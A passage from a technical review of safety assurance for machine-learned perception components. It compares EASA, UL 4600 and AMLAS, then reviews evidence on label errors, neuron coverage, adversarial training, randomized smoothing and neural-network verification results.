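| Characteristic | For the runway camera |
|---|---|
| Precision | How closely its outputs match the labels in the data |
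| Behaviour | What it does inside and outside its intended conditions |
| Expected error | How often it will be wrong in use |
| Confidence | How sure engineers are, statistically, of its outputs |
| Sensitivity | How much the output changes when the image changes a little |
| Data completeness | Whether the data cover the whole range of valid images |

EASA's list overlaps with this one more than the dispute suggests, since developers following either one measure performance, stability and completeness. The difference is that developers following EASA's list also describe their architecture, justify their choice of learning method and document each step of data preparation. It is an open question whether this extra documentation makes a network any safer if the network tests well.

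For a component at DAL D, how the developer arrived at the network probably makes little difference, because a few thousand good test images can show that the error rate is low enough for a minor function. At higher levels, the number of tests required under the 3/p rule makes direct measurement impractical, so most of the remaining evidence is about the development process, as in IEC 61508.

### UL 4600 and its prompts

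The testing company UL published the first edition of UL 4600 in April 2020 and the third in March 2023. UL wrote it for products that operate without human supervision, especially road vehicles. A company has to write a safety case, also called an assurance argument, and have an independent assessor check it. UL requires no particular technique and sets no driving test for the vehicle.

Much of the text consists of prompt elements. Each is a short entry that names a hazard, a design question or a common mistake, and the safety case has to deal with it. There are four grades, which differ in what a developer must do to leave the prompt out:

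| Grade | To leave the prompt out, a developer must |
|---|---|
| Mandatory | (not possible) |
| Required | show that it does not apply to the product |
| Highly recommended | record a reason |
| Recommended | do nothing |

A prompt about laser sensors, for instance, does not apply to a vehicle that has none. But a company cannot skip a required prompt just because addressing it is expensive or because engineers think the risk is small.

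The prompts on machine learning in clause 8.5 of UL 4600 cover the training and testing data, how well the learned function handles variation in its inputs, and changes to its behaviour once the vehicle is on the road. The clause's requirements rely heavily on the word "acceptable", which UL ties to the level of risk that the safety case itself sets for the vehicle.

Suppose a company is building a driverless lorry whose network learned from images that people had labelled, and a prompt concerns wrong labels in the training data. If the prompt is required, the company has to address it because it plainly applies. It could have two people label each image, audit a random sample, or show by experiment that the network does equally well when 2% of the labels are wrong. If the prompt is highly recommended, the company could instead write that it did not address the prompt because its annotators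 are experienced, and the assessor would have to decide whether that reason is adequate.

In IEC 61508 a technique may have no grade at SIL 1 and be highly recommended at SIL 3, whereas a UL 4600 prompt has the same grade whatever the risk. The prompt on labels is as compulsory for a shuttle bus at walking pace as for a lorry on the motorway. The answers must reflect the difference in risk, because a 2% labelling error rate may be acceptable for the bus but not for the lorry. UL 4600 resembles ISO/PAS 8800 in this respect.

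A highly recommended row in IEC 61508 also requires a developer to carry out the technique, while a mandatory prompt only requires them to discuss a subject, and they may conclude that it needs no further work. The prompts therefore do little to guarantee effort. They are better at preventing oversights, such as leaving fog out of a dataset, though they can cover only mistakes that someone has already made or imagined.

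### AMLAS: an argument with no grades

Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS), which Hawkins and five colleagues published at the University of York in 2021, uses no grades. AMLAS and UL 4600 were both among the sources considered in drafting ED-324.

The method has six stages. For the warehouse truck that must stop for people, they would go roughly as follows:

1. Developers describe the truck, the warehouse and the part that the network plays in preventing a collision.
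2. They turn "stop for people" into requirements for the network, such as the share of people it must detect at ten metres, and argue that these are enough to prevent the collision.
3. They write requirements for the data under four headings (relevance, completeness, accuracy and balance), collect the images and check them.
4. They train the network, and record why they chose this type of model and these settings.
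5. They verify it on images that the people who trained it have not seen.
6. They install it in the truck and test it there, including what happens when the camera fails.

Hawkins's stop-sign example follows much the same order. Each stage comes with a template for part of the argument, a diagram of claims and evidence with blanks to fill in. In the third stage, one blank is for the claim that the data are complete, and the results that support it go below. An assessor can see at once if a blank is empty.

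The assessor cannot tell from the diagram whether the contents are any good. Developers could write "The data contain people in all expected postures" whether they had checked three postures or thirty. AMLAS also has no column for the integrity level. Every developer goes through all six stages and has to argue for how much work is enough at each.

### Do objectives age more slowly?

There is some evidence that EASA can add new methods without rewording its objectives. MLEAP, a project in the EU's Horizon Europe research programme, studied how to check data, generalisation and robustness. Its first findings went into the 2024 concept paper as suggested methods, and EASA (2024) intended the final report to support its rulemaking. If objective DM-07 had named a particular plot, EASA would have had to change the objective to suggest a different one.

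The objectives still depend on the kind of learning, however. DM-06 calls for three datasets, which suits a network that learns from a fixed collection of images. A controller that learns by trial and error in a simulator generates its own data during training, and dividing those data into three sets would mean little. EASA needed a new issue of its paper to cover such systems, and the ED-324 committee has a separate analysis of the gaps due in June 2027. The objectives have remained applicable to new methods for the same kind of learning, but they needed revision within about two years when the kind of learning changed. UL's prompts and the stages of AMLAS may remain applicable for longer, because most of them concern questions that are relevant to any learned component.

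### Would two assessors agree?

The drawback of this durability is that the assessor must decide what is enough. Giving ten assessors the same file and comparing their decisions would directly test how well that works. The evidence for learned components in aircraft is less direct.

The two main regulators both helped draft the same standard, but the FAA is concerned about process and EASA about timing and scope. Bezzecchi and colleagues fear that companies will have to go through certification twice, at a cost that could keep machine learning out of aircraft. They work for helicopter and avionics makers that would bear that cost, but the disagreement they describe is real. The 1,800 comments on the first ballot also suggest that specialists read the draft in many ways, although many comments on any draft are about wording.

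The loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod, which killed 14 people, shows that people can agree too easily that a system is safe, even when it is a conventional aircraft. Charles Haddon-Cave's 2009 inquiry found that the Nimrod's safety case was full of errors and that an independent adviser had signed it off anyway. The people involved largely agreed with one another and had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe. An assurance argument makes it easy to collect evidence for what one already believes.

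Technique tables do not remove this problem. An assessor using the IEC 61508 tables can quickly check that a technique was applied, and two assessors will usually agree. Deciding whether it was applied well enough to matter takes as much judgement as it does in aviation, and the tables make that judgement easier to skip. EASA's scheme makes the judgement explicit, which is better than the tables for an expert assessor with enough time but worse for an inexperienced one with a deadline.

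EASA could easily remove some of the variation. For DM-06, it could set a maximum overlap between datasets and require developers to keep all frames from one flight in the same dataset. For LM-14, it could name an acceptable statistical method and a confidence level. These rules would go out of date no faster than the objectives, since they depend on arithmetic and record-keeping rather than the current design of neural networks. Data completeness is harder to standardize, because a minimum number of images per combination is only worth setting if that number is related to how often the network fails.

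## Evidence on dataset checks and neural-network coverage

Nearly every list discussed so far includes checks on data, and several include some form of structural coverage. Justifying a grade for such a technique requires evidence that doing more of it is associated with fewer dangerous errors, or at least with a more accurate count of them. Researchers have tested some of these techniques, mostly on public image datasets.

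### Label errors in test sets

*Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (Penquitt, Klees et al., 2026) relabelled four datasets used to compare object detectors: KITTI and Cityscapes, which contain street scenes, and COCO and Pascal VOC, which contain everyday scenes. Annotators first marked every object they could see, over three rounds, with each round adding objects the earlier ones had missed. Others drew the boxes, and at least 11 people judged what each box contained. Experts then reviewed 500 or 600 images per dataset to estimate how many visible objects still had no label.

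| Dataset | Visible objects without a label, originally | After relabelling | Large, clear objects without a label | Large, clear objects with a misplaced box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes | 11.1% | 3.8% | 3.6% | 2.1% |
| KITTI | 41.5% | 11.6% | 2.4% | 5.5% |
| Pascal VOC | 18.6% | 9.3% | 2.4% | 4.1% |
| COCO | 13.1% | 6.1% | 7.3% | 9.5% |

KITTI's 41.5% is high because it includes objects in "don't care" regions, which the dataset's creators chose not to label. The last two columns are a fairer guide to real mistakes because they cover only objects at least 40 pixels tall that annotators identified with at least 80% agreement. They give the errors as a percentage of all the original labels. Wrong class names were rare, at 1.2% or less by the same count.

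Missing labels can hide the errors a safety test is meant to find. Suppose a test set contains 1,000 pedestrians, and annotators failed to label 40 of them. The network misses 50 pedestrians, including 30 of the unlabelled ones, because small or half-hidden people are hard for both annotators and the network to spot. The measured miss rate is 20 out of 960 labelled pedestrians, or 2.1%, when the true rate is 5%. The network's correct detections of the other ten unlabelled pedestrians also count as false alarms.

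Penquitt and colleagues measured how much the new labels changed the mean average precision of six detectors trained on the original labels. On COCO the scores fell by up to 5 points out of 100, and on Pascal VOC by up to 7. Hawkins's stop-sign example uses the same metric with a threshold of 0.90, so a fall of 5 points would turn a pass at 0.92 into a fail at 0.87. On Cityscapes every score rose, by 2 to 10 points. On KITTI the three detectors tuned to the dataset lost 39 to 51 points, though much of that must come from the regions they had learned to ignore.

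Penquitt and colleagues describe the detectors' ranking as largely stable, which holds for the everyday photographs. On the street scenes, however, Grounding DINO rose from fourth place to first on KITTI and from fourth to second on Cityscapes. A carmaker could therefore have chosen a different network using the original labels than using the revised ones.

The study also found that annotators tended to accept a class proposed to them. For COCO's kitchen objects, the proposed class got 16.8 percentage points more support than when annotators judged the same objects without a proposal, although KITTI showed no such effect. A reviewer checking a colleague's finished labels may therefore agree too readily, and will not find missing boxes by looking only at existing ones. Labelling a sample again from scratch avoids both problems.

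Software is a poor substitute for the second look. The best method that Penquitt and colleagues tried on Cityscapes found 44% of the label errors, and only 28% of the items it flagged were errors. This method was also the simplest. It runs a detector and lists the detections that have no matching label, starting with those that have the highest confidence. Three published methods did worse than this one on all four datasets. *Learning to Detect Label Errors by Making Them* (2025) describes a network trained on deliberately inserted label errors and reports better results than earlier methods on both simulated and real errors. But any tool that relies on a detector to find missing objects will have difficulty finding those that detectors overlook, including the 30 pedestrians in the example.

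For test sets, this evidence would support rating independent relabelling of a sample "highly recommended" at every SIL. Label errors are common and change the measured result, and relabelling cut the share of missing objects by at least half. The sample size needed at each SIL depends more on arithmetic than on experiment. Supporting a claim of fewer than one miss in 10,000 requires 30,000 objects. If 2% of the labels are wrong, about 600 of them are unreliable, far more than the few real misses that would leave the claim unsupported. At that level, developers would have to relabel the whole test set.

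The evidence for correcting training labels is weaker. Penquitt and colleagues changed the test labels but not the detectors, so their main results do not show how many dangerous errors a developer would prevent by correcting the training set. These results support a grade of "Recommended" at most.

### Held-out accuracy and new conditions

Even with perfect labels, a test result applies only to the conditions in the test set. Suppose the warehouse truck's network misses 1% of people by day and 10% at night. If a tenth of the test images were taken at night, the measured miss rate is 1.9%. In a warehouse that operates half its hours at night, the rate will be 5.5%. Developers can predict this increase if they recorded day and night results separately, but they can't predict the rate in steam or dust if no test image shows either.

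An experiment with image generators suggests that accuracy can fall abruptly outside the training range. *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?* (2026) tested networks that draw simple shapes with specified attributes. When the specified position was outside the range seen in training, the share of shapes drawn at the right size fell from 96.0% to 20.8%, even though the sizes were not new. Because the change in position affected accuracy on size, a developer who had tested the two attributes separately would have had no warning.

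Once an image classifier is reasonably accurate, its accuracy on familiar images is almost no help in predicting how well it can be used to detect unfamiliar (out-of-distribution) ones. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) compared 56 versions of a classifier, each trained differently, and measured how well various methods could use them to detect such inputs. The standard version classified 76% of ordinary test images correctly. Among versions less accurate than that, higher accuracy went with better detection (a rank correlation of 0.38, where 1 would be perfect agreement). Among the rest, the correlation was −0.08.

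Neither experiment measured a detector's accuracy in a new place, and the first used drawings far simpler than any street scene. They still give a standards committee good reason to separate two techniques that lists tend to combine. Measuring accuracy on held-out data deserves the top grade, because without it a developer has no accuracy figure. Testing on data from a site, season or camera absent from the training set deserves its own row, because a good held-out score can't replace it. "Recommended" would be a cautious grade for that test, and "highly recommended" would be justified wherever the operational design domain includes places from which the developers have no data.

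### Coverage of scene attributes

The measures for data coverage in AIST's guideline, EASA's objectives and Hawkins's example are all based on the assumption that a dataset with more combinations of conditions leads to fewer failures. The shape-drawing study tested this assumption directly, though not on a perception task, by leaving some combinations of attributes out of the training images and then asking the network to draw them.

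| Attributes combined | Share of combinations in training | Accuracy on the missing combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Colour and shape | 25% | 38.4% |
| Colour and shape, same lists of colours and shapes | 75% | 100% |
| Size and shape | 75% | 93.7% for shape, 72.3% for size |
| Shape and number of objects | 75% | 10.0% for shape, 46.4% for number |

The first two rows support the assumption, since more coverage produced far better results. The other rows show why a minimum percentage would be a poor requirement. At 75% coverage, accuracy ranged from perfect to nearly useless depending on which attributes the researchers combined. A developer can't know beforehand whether combining fog and distance will give results like those for colour and shape or like those for shape and number.

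Percentage coverage may not be the right measure. Across twelve training runs with different numbers of colours and shapes, it explained about half the variation in accuracy (R² = 0.49). The number of colours in which the network had seen each shape explained somewhat more (0.62, on a logarithmic scale), and every run with at least six colours per shape reached 100% accuracy. Six colours are 75% of a list of eight, but only 37.5% of a list of sixteen. A rule requiring 75% coverage would therefore require twice as many colours from a developer who listed sixteen as from one who listed eight. Twelve runs are too few to settle which measure is best, but under any percentage rule the number required grows with the length of the list, and this applies to lists of weather and lighting conditions too.

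This evidence only weakly supports a grade. Checking which combinations a dataset lacks takes little effort and can reveal a gap, so "recommended" seems fair, with "highly recommended" for any condition identified in the hazard analysis. The evidence doesn't support a required percentage at any SIL, or AIST's choice of pairwise coverage at one level and a stricter rule at the next.

### Neuron coverage and its variants

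A single image can achieve nearly full code coverage, so researchers chose to measure coverage of the network's neurons instead. A neuron combines several numbers into one output, as each φ term does in Braband and Schäbe's simple formula.

Neuron coverage is the share of neurons whose output exceeds a threshold on at least one test input:

NC = (neurons with output above t for some test input) / (all neurons).

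Take a network with five neurons, outputs scaled from 0 to 1, and three test images:

| Neuron | Image A | Image B | Image C | Highest output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| 5 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

With a threshold of 0.5, image A activates neurons 1 and 4, so coverage is 40%. Image B adds neuron 2, which raises coverage to 60%. Image C activates only neuron 4 and adds nothing, even if it is the only image the network gets wrong. The same three images reach 80% coverage with a threshold of 0.25, but only 20% with a threshold of 0.75.

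Other researchers soon proposed finer measures. Usman, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks*, built a tool that calculates neuron coverage and five variants:

| Variant | What it counts |
|---|---|
| k-multisection neuron coverage | Divide each neuron's range of outputs in training into k sections, and count the sections that tests reach |
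| Neuron boundary coverage | Outputs above or below the range seen in training |
| Strong neuron activation coverage | Outputs above that range only |
| Top-k neuron coverage | Neurons that are ever among the k most active in their layer |
| Coverage modelled on MC/DC | Cases in which a change in one neuron by itself changes a neuron in the next layer |

Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) is a strict code metric that checks whether each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. *Testing Deep Neural Networks* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2018) adapts it for neural networks in four versions. Another family of metrics, surprise coverage, measures how far the network's internal response to a test input differs from its responses to the training data. For most of these measures, someone has to choose settings such as k or a threshold.

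### From DeepXplore to the 2020 experiments

In *DeepXplore*, Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) introduced neuron coverage, the share of a network's neurons that test inputs activate. They found that one random input gave 100% code coverage in most of the systems they tested but activated less than 10% of the neurons. Their tool altered inputs to make several networks with the same task give different outputs, while also activating more neurons. It found thousands of errors across 15 networks and five datasets. One driving network steered left in a road scene but steered right, into the guardrail, when the tool darkened the image slightly. Retraining on the altered inputs raised accuracy by up to 3%.

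These discoveries were useful, but it is hard to tell how much neuron coverage contributed to them, because a search for inputs on which networks disagree will find errors whether or not it also measures neuron coverage. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (Li et al., 2019) made this objection to the field in general. Its preliminary experiments suggested that earlier studies had found faults because they searched for adversarial examples rather than because their tests had high coverage.

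Two larger studies followed in 2020. In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) used four networks that read handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset), two that classify small photographs (CIFAR-10) and two that steer a car. They modified two standard methods of generating adversarial examples so that the results also activated more neurons, and produced 2,095 test suites of 100 images each. They compared coverage with the share of images that fooled the network, separately for each combination of network, method and threshold, using four thresholds.

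Of the 64 comparisons, 33 showed a negative correlation and only two showed a strong positive one (0.76 and 0.75), both from the same digit-classification network under the same attack. Higher coverage also tended to make the images less natural. In one test on digits, raising coverage by about 40% led the network to classify 45% of the images as "8", although each digit was equally common.

Some of the negative results may be due to the method. The added term pulled the search away from its original aim of fooling the network, and average success fell from 65% without the term to 35% at its strongest setting. This weakens the claim that high coverage is harmful, but not the conclusion that coverage is an unreliable guide to how many errors a test suite will reveal.

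In *Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality*, Yan, Tao and colleagues (2020) followed a developer's process of adding tests and fixing the problems they found. They used eight networks trained on MNIST, CIFAR-10 or photographs of house numbers. For each network, they repeated the same step ten times: they added 250 images chosen to raise coverage, retrained the network and measured its robustness to attack. They then compared 12 measures of coverage with 11 measures of robustness using Kendall's tau, a rank correlation. All 132 correlations were between −0.4 and 0.4, with no consistent direction.

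Yan and colleagues also set an attack program to fool the networks while barely changing the coverage, and it still succeeded almost every time. Two test suites can therefore have the same coverage even if one exposes many errors and the other exposes none. A coverage-guided tool was worse at finding errors than an ordinary attack method on seven of the eight networks, and it distorted the images more.

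### Newer criteria and their defenders

Later studies mostly produced similar results. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) repeated the work of Yan and colleagues and again found that higher coverage did not bring better networks. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) examined whether seven criteria, including two kinds of surprise coverage, correlated with the number of faults that test sets revealed. Significant positive correlations were rare across 210 combinations of network, criterion and test-set size, and no criterion showed them consistently.

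Some researchers responded by designing better criteria. Gerasimou, Eniser and colleagues (2020), in *Importance-Driven Deep Learning System Testing*, count only the neurons that matter most to the network's decisions, and report that their measure helps judge how varied a test set is. In 2023, Yuan and colleagues proposed Neural Coverage (NLC), which needs no threshold. It measures how widely neuron outputs spread and how they vary together. In their own experiments, it did better than earlier criteria at ranking test sets and at guiding a search for new tests.

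Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) found in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* that NLC lacks basic properties of a coverage measure. If two tests produce outputs of +10 and −10 in a neuron, the variance is 100. Adding two tests with outputs of +5 and −5 lowers the variance to 62.5, so extra testing can appear to reduce coverage. Yuan and colleagues had avoided this by ignoring any test that lowers the score, but the score then depends on the order of the tests. When Kim and colleagues shuffled the same test images 20 times, the lowest score was up to 10.4% below the highest. NLC also has no maximum, so developers can't use it to decide when to stop testing.

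Kim and colleagues also questioned how Yuan and colleagues had ranked the test sets. In one comparison, Yuan and colleagues assumed that ordinary images were better at revealing faults than slightly perturbed ones that the network still classified the same way. When Kim and colleagues checked this on 101 networks with deliberately inserted faults, the ordinary images exposed 44 and the perturbed images 46. They accept that the other experiment, in which NLC guided the search for new tests, was properly designed. NLC may therefore be useful for generating tests even though it fails as a measure of how complete testing is.

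*Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 89 papers, helps to explain why the dispute has lasted. It found no agreed way to evaluate a coverage criterion. Fifty of the studies used LeNet, a family of small digit-reading networks. Thirty-six studies of test generators counted the errors new inputs revealed, but only eight examined what the coverage guidance itself had contributed. Without that comparison, a study is open to Li's objection from 2019. Most of the research also treats successful adversarial attacks as the faults to find, and these are quite different from failures such as missing a pedestrian in fog.

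### An unexecuted statement and an inactive neuron

Code coverage is useful because it shows which code the tests never ran. If the line that trips a reactor on high pressure never ran during testing, no test can have revealed a mistake in it. The developer knows which line it is and which requirement it serves, and can write a test that reaches it. Coverage doesn't prove that a program is correct, though, and Harel-Canada and colleagues cite research that questions how well it predicts the number of bugs a test suite finds.

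An inactive neuron provides no such information, because the network still calculated its low output from the image, and the right answer may require a low value. In the five-neuron example, neuron 3 never exceeds 0.2, but it took part in all three tests. One high output also doesn't mean that a neuron has been tested, because the network's behaviour depends on the outputs of many neurons together and varies continuously with them. Yan and colleagues similarly argue that running a new statement usually exercises a new function, while activating a neuron may not.

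The comparison with code works best for a neuron whose output is exactly zero in every test. The next layer multiplies that output by its own weights, so an error in those weights would have had no effect on any result. But in the experiments by Harel-Canada and colleagues, the original images already activated 86% of neurons on average at a threshold of zero, which left few for further tests to cover. The remaining neurons may also stay at zero in use, and unlike a line of code, they have no requirement attached that a developer could use to decide what test to write.

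Neuron coverage should therefore get a dash at every SIL in a table modelled on IEC 61508. Developers may use it alongside other search methods to help generate tests, but should count only the errors those tests find. "Not recommended" would be a more accurate rating for its use as a criterion for when testing is complete, since a developer could raise the percentage with unnatural images and leave the dangerous cases untested. The same applies to its variants until someone shows that one of them predicts faults across different networks, preferably faults developers have met in practice. Kim and colleagues note that no comprehensive benchmark of such faults exists yet.

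A committee that wants a row to replace branch coverage would do better to choose a method that counts features of the inputs. In one such method, Kim and colleagues' input distribution coverage, a second network reduces images to a small set of features and a program counts the combinations that the tests include. They report that this coverage correlates strongly with fault detection. A developer can also count combinations from a written list of attributes, as in AIST's guideline, which makes the gaps easy to interpret. If no test image shows a junction in fog, for example, the developer knows to collect some.

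## Evidence on robust training, formal verification and input monitoring

Dataset checks and coverage metrics help developers find out what a network does. The lists also include adversarial training, which changes the network; randomized smoothing and formal verification, which prove properties of it; and monitors and redundant networks, which are meant to catch its errors in use. Researchers have measured all of these, some in annual competitions or on public leaderboards, so a committee has much more evidence on them than on most other techniques in the lists.

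### Adversarial training

In ordinary training, developers adjust a network's parameters to reduce its average error on the training images. In adversarial training, they add a step. For each image, a program searches for the small change that raises the error most, and developers then adjust the parameters to reduce the error on the changed image. *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of robustness testing, credits Madry and colleagues with formulating this as a min-max problem, which looks like this:

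min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(F(x + δ), y) ]

θ stands for the parameters of the network F, x is an image, y is its label, δ is the change to the image and L is the error. The condition on δ means that no pixel value may change by more than ε. For the small photographs of CIFAR-10, ε is usually 8/255, or about 3% of the brightness range, which a person would hardly notice. The program finds δ by repeatedly changing the pixels a little in the direction that increases the error and trimming any change beyond ε. Each search takes several passes through the network, so training takes several times as long.

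RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tests networks with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. The figures below are the percentages of test images each network classifies correctly.

| Network | Ordinary images | Images under attack |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes), normal training | 94.8% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training by Madry and colleagues (2018) | 87.1% | 44.0% |
| CIFAR-10, top entry | 93.7% | 73.7% |
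| CIFAR-100 (100 classes), top entry | 75.2% | 42.7% |

The effect is large and has grown, but it is weaker on the harder task. Achieving it also takes a lot of data. The top CIFAR-10 entry used 300 million synthetic images in addition to a training set of 50,000.

The standard attacks matter because many defences have failed against them. Four entries near the bottom of the CIFAR-10 leaderboard classify 89% to 94% of ordinary images correctly but fewer than 2% under attack. According to *Auto-ART*, when researchers retested more than 50 defended networks with AutoAttack, most proved over 10 percentage points less robust than originally reported. *Does simple trump complex?* (2025) notes that a network trained against one attack may also fail against another. To be useful to an assessor, a row recommending "adversarial training" would therefore also have to name the attacks used in the test.

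#### The cost on ordinary images

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares 186 robust networks with several baselines, including normally trained networks of the same design. Where an exact match was available, the robust networks were less accurate on ordinary inputs by an average of 8 percentage points on CIFAR-10, 14 on CIFAR-100 and 9 on ImageNet, a much larger set of everyday photographs. On ImageNet the loss ranged from nothing to more than 20 points. The leaderboard suggests a loss of only about one point on CIFAR-10. Bunzel argues that the larger loss usually stays hidden because papers on robust networks almost never report what a normally trained network achieves, which is up to 99.5% on CIFAR-10.

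Whether that is a good trade depends on how often someone attacks. The ImageNet networks in Bunzel's comparison classify 47% of attacked images correctly on average. If a normal network gets all of those wrong but does 8.5 points better on the rest, adversarial training reduces the total number of errors only when attackers alter more than about 15% of the images:

8.5 / (8.5 + 46.7) ≈ 0.15.

In a locked warehouse, where nobody alters the images, robust training would only make the truck miss more people. On a public road, the number of errors is a poor guide to risk, since an attacker can choose a busy junction, and one altered stop sign there may matter more than a thousand misread billboards. Even so, the top CIFAR-10 entry fails on 26% of attacked images, while the weakest SIL band allows a failure probability of no more than 10%.

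#### Snow and rain

Most of the input changes that worry safety engineers are not caused by an attacker. In *From Snow to Rain*, Martínez-Martínez, Brown and colleagues (2026) compared training methods on traffic signs in snow and rain. Adversarial training did worse than methods that use a learned model of the weather to generate snowy or rainy training images. The strongest method combined the two by searching the weather model for the worst snow or rain, but it took more computing. Adding random modelled weather to the training images performed nearly as well, with no statistically significant loss of accuracy.

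*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) reports similar benefits for snow, haze, rain, shadow and loss of colour. The networks in those tests were not trained on the more severe levels of each condition. At the mildest of these levels, all the training methods did about equally well in snow, so a test in light snow would not have distinguished them. Hawkins's test with increasing haze would be a good way to compare them.

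Both studies concern traffic signs, and neither shows that the benefit extends to pedestrians. But they suggest that AIST's guideline, which lists adversarial training at level 2 of its robustness measures, is missing an entry for training on modelled weather. Such training addresses a more common hazard than adversarial training does, apparently with smaller drawbacks.

### Randomized smoothing

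A developer who trains against attacks still doesn't know whether a cleverer attack would succeed. Randomized smoothing gives a guarantee for a particular image. It works as follows:

1. Make many copies of the image and add random noise to each, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ.
2. Run the network on every copy and count the answers.
3. Return the most frequent answer.
4. Calculate how far the original image could change without altering that answer.

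*Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (2025) gives the formula for step 4, which is due to Cohen and colleagues:

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

R is the certified radius, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. p_A is a lower limit on the probability of the most frequent answer, and p_B is an upper limit on the probability of the runner-up. Both limits come from counting sampled answers, so the guarantee holds with a stated confidence, such as 95% or 99.9%.

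Suppose the truck's network has to answer "person" or "no person", σ is 0.5 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, and the counts show that at least 90% of noisy copies give "person". Then p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, and

R = 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) = 0.64.

The guarantee is that no change smaller than 0.64 can alter the answer. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixel values. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. If every value changes by the same amount, the guarantee covers a change of 0.64 divided by the square root of 150,528, or about 0.0017, per value. That is less than half of one step on the usual scale of 255, and far less than the change fog makes to an image.

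The number of copies also limits the radius. If all 100,000 copies give the same answer, the 3/p rule puts p_A above 0.99997 with 95% confidence. For two classes this gives R = 0.5 × 4.0 = 2.0, the largest radius a developer can certify with these settings, even if the person in the picture is obvious. A larger σ raises this limit, but the noise also starts to hide the person.

Certification is also slow. *RRISE* (2026) notes that Cohen and colleagues used up to 100,000 copies per image, and that certifying the 50,000 images of the ImageNet validation set would take over 1,500 hours on a graphics processor, or nearly two minutes per image. A camera on a truck may deliver ten images a second, so developers can certify a test set this way but not the images the camera captures as the truck drives.

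Smoothing works badly on a network trained without noise. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) compares methods on CIFAR-10 by certified accuracy, the share of test images that a network classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least a given size. It measures the radius differently, as the sum of the absolute changes to the pixels.

| Method | Certified accuracy at radius 0.5 | At radius 3.0 |
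|---|---|---|
| Earlier methods, normal training | 10% to 13% | 7% to 10% |
| Earlier methods, training with noise | 56% to 70% | 6% to 29% |
| The new method | 84% to 86% | 76% to 81% |

With ten classes, the result in the first row is little better than guessing. The new method does much better and is nearly ten times faster. It is faster because it replaces most of the counting with a linear approximation of the network around each image, so an assessor should check whether the calculated radius is still a true lower bound or only a good estimate.

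All these guarantees concern changes that an attacker or a noisy sensor adds to the pixels, so they don't cover a person who changes posture. *Position* (2025), which argues that certified robustness does not yet make a model secure, also describes the guarantee in terms of changes added to the pixels.

### What a verifier proves

Smoothing treats the network as a black box, whereas a formal verifier analyzes the network's formula and tries to prove that the output meets a given condition for every input in a given set. The verifier either finds a proof, finds a counterexample (an input in the set that breaks the condition), or runs out of time without an answer.

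A tiny network illustrates the method. It has one input x between −1 and 1 and two neurons, h₁ = max(0, x) and h₂ = max(0, −x), and its output is h₁ + h₂. The condition to prove is that the output never exceeds 1.5. The verifier first calculates that each neuron lies between 0 and 1, so the output lies between 0 and 2. This bound is too loose to prove the condition, so the verifier splits the problem by the sign of x. If x is negative or zero, h₁ is 0 and the output is at most 1. If x is positive, h₂ is 0 and the output is again at most 1, so the condition holds in both cases.

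The best current tools work this way, with much tighter bounds and many more splits, each of which can double the number of cases. *Certified Learning under Distribution Shift* (2026) points out that, for some networks, any verifier that always reaches an answer takes time exponential in the number of neurons. It also warns against the common shortcut of concluding that a network is robust because an attack failed, since the attack may have been a poor one.

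#### The 2026 competition

Researchers compare their verifiers every year at VNN-COMP. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports the latest results. Thirteen tools took part. The main track had 3,373 problems across 24 benchmarks. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 problems (94%), with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The table gives its results on six benchmarks.

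| Network | Parameters | Condition | Proved | Counter-example | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision advice for aircraft (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | Ten rules on five inputs | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Remaining life of an aircraft part | 60,000 to 262,000 | Output stays in range, or moves in the right direction | 45 | 17 | 0 |
| Indoor objects (MetaRoom) | 0.5 to 7.4 million | Same answer after a tiny camera movement | 93 | 6 | 1 |
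| Everyday photographs (Tiny ImageNet) | 3.6 million | Same answer after small pixel changes | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9 to 1.8 million | Same answer after small pixel changes | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Everyday photographs (VGG16) | 138 million | Same answer after changes to between one pixel value and all 150,528 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

Size alone no longer prevents verification, since α,β-CROWN solved every problem on the largest network. But some designs remain difficult, such as transformers, the type of network behind language models. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reports about 54 seconds per input for a transformer with 265,000 parameters.

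The results on traffic signs are more troubling. The three networks classify between 82% and 96% of German signs correctly, but the tools proved none of the 45 conditions, and the winner found counterexamples to 36. The benchmark uses only nine images. Still, a developer who measured only ordinary accuracy would not have detected the problem. A verifier is useful here even without a proof, because each counterexample is a failure that anyone can reproduce.

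The share of problems solved isn't an estimate of how robust networks are in general. To make the competition harder, for example, the researchers who proposed the Tiny ImageNet benchmark left out images on which a simple method already succeeds.

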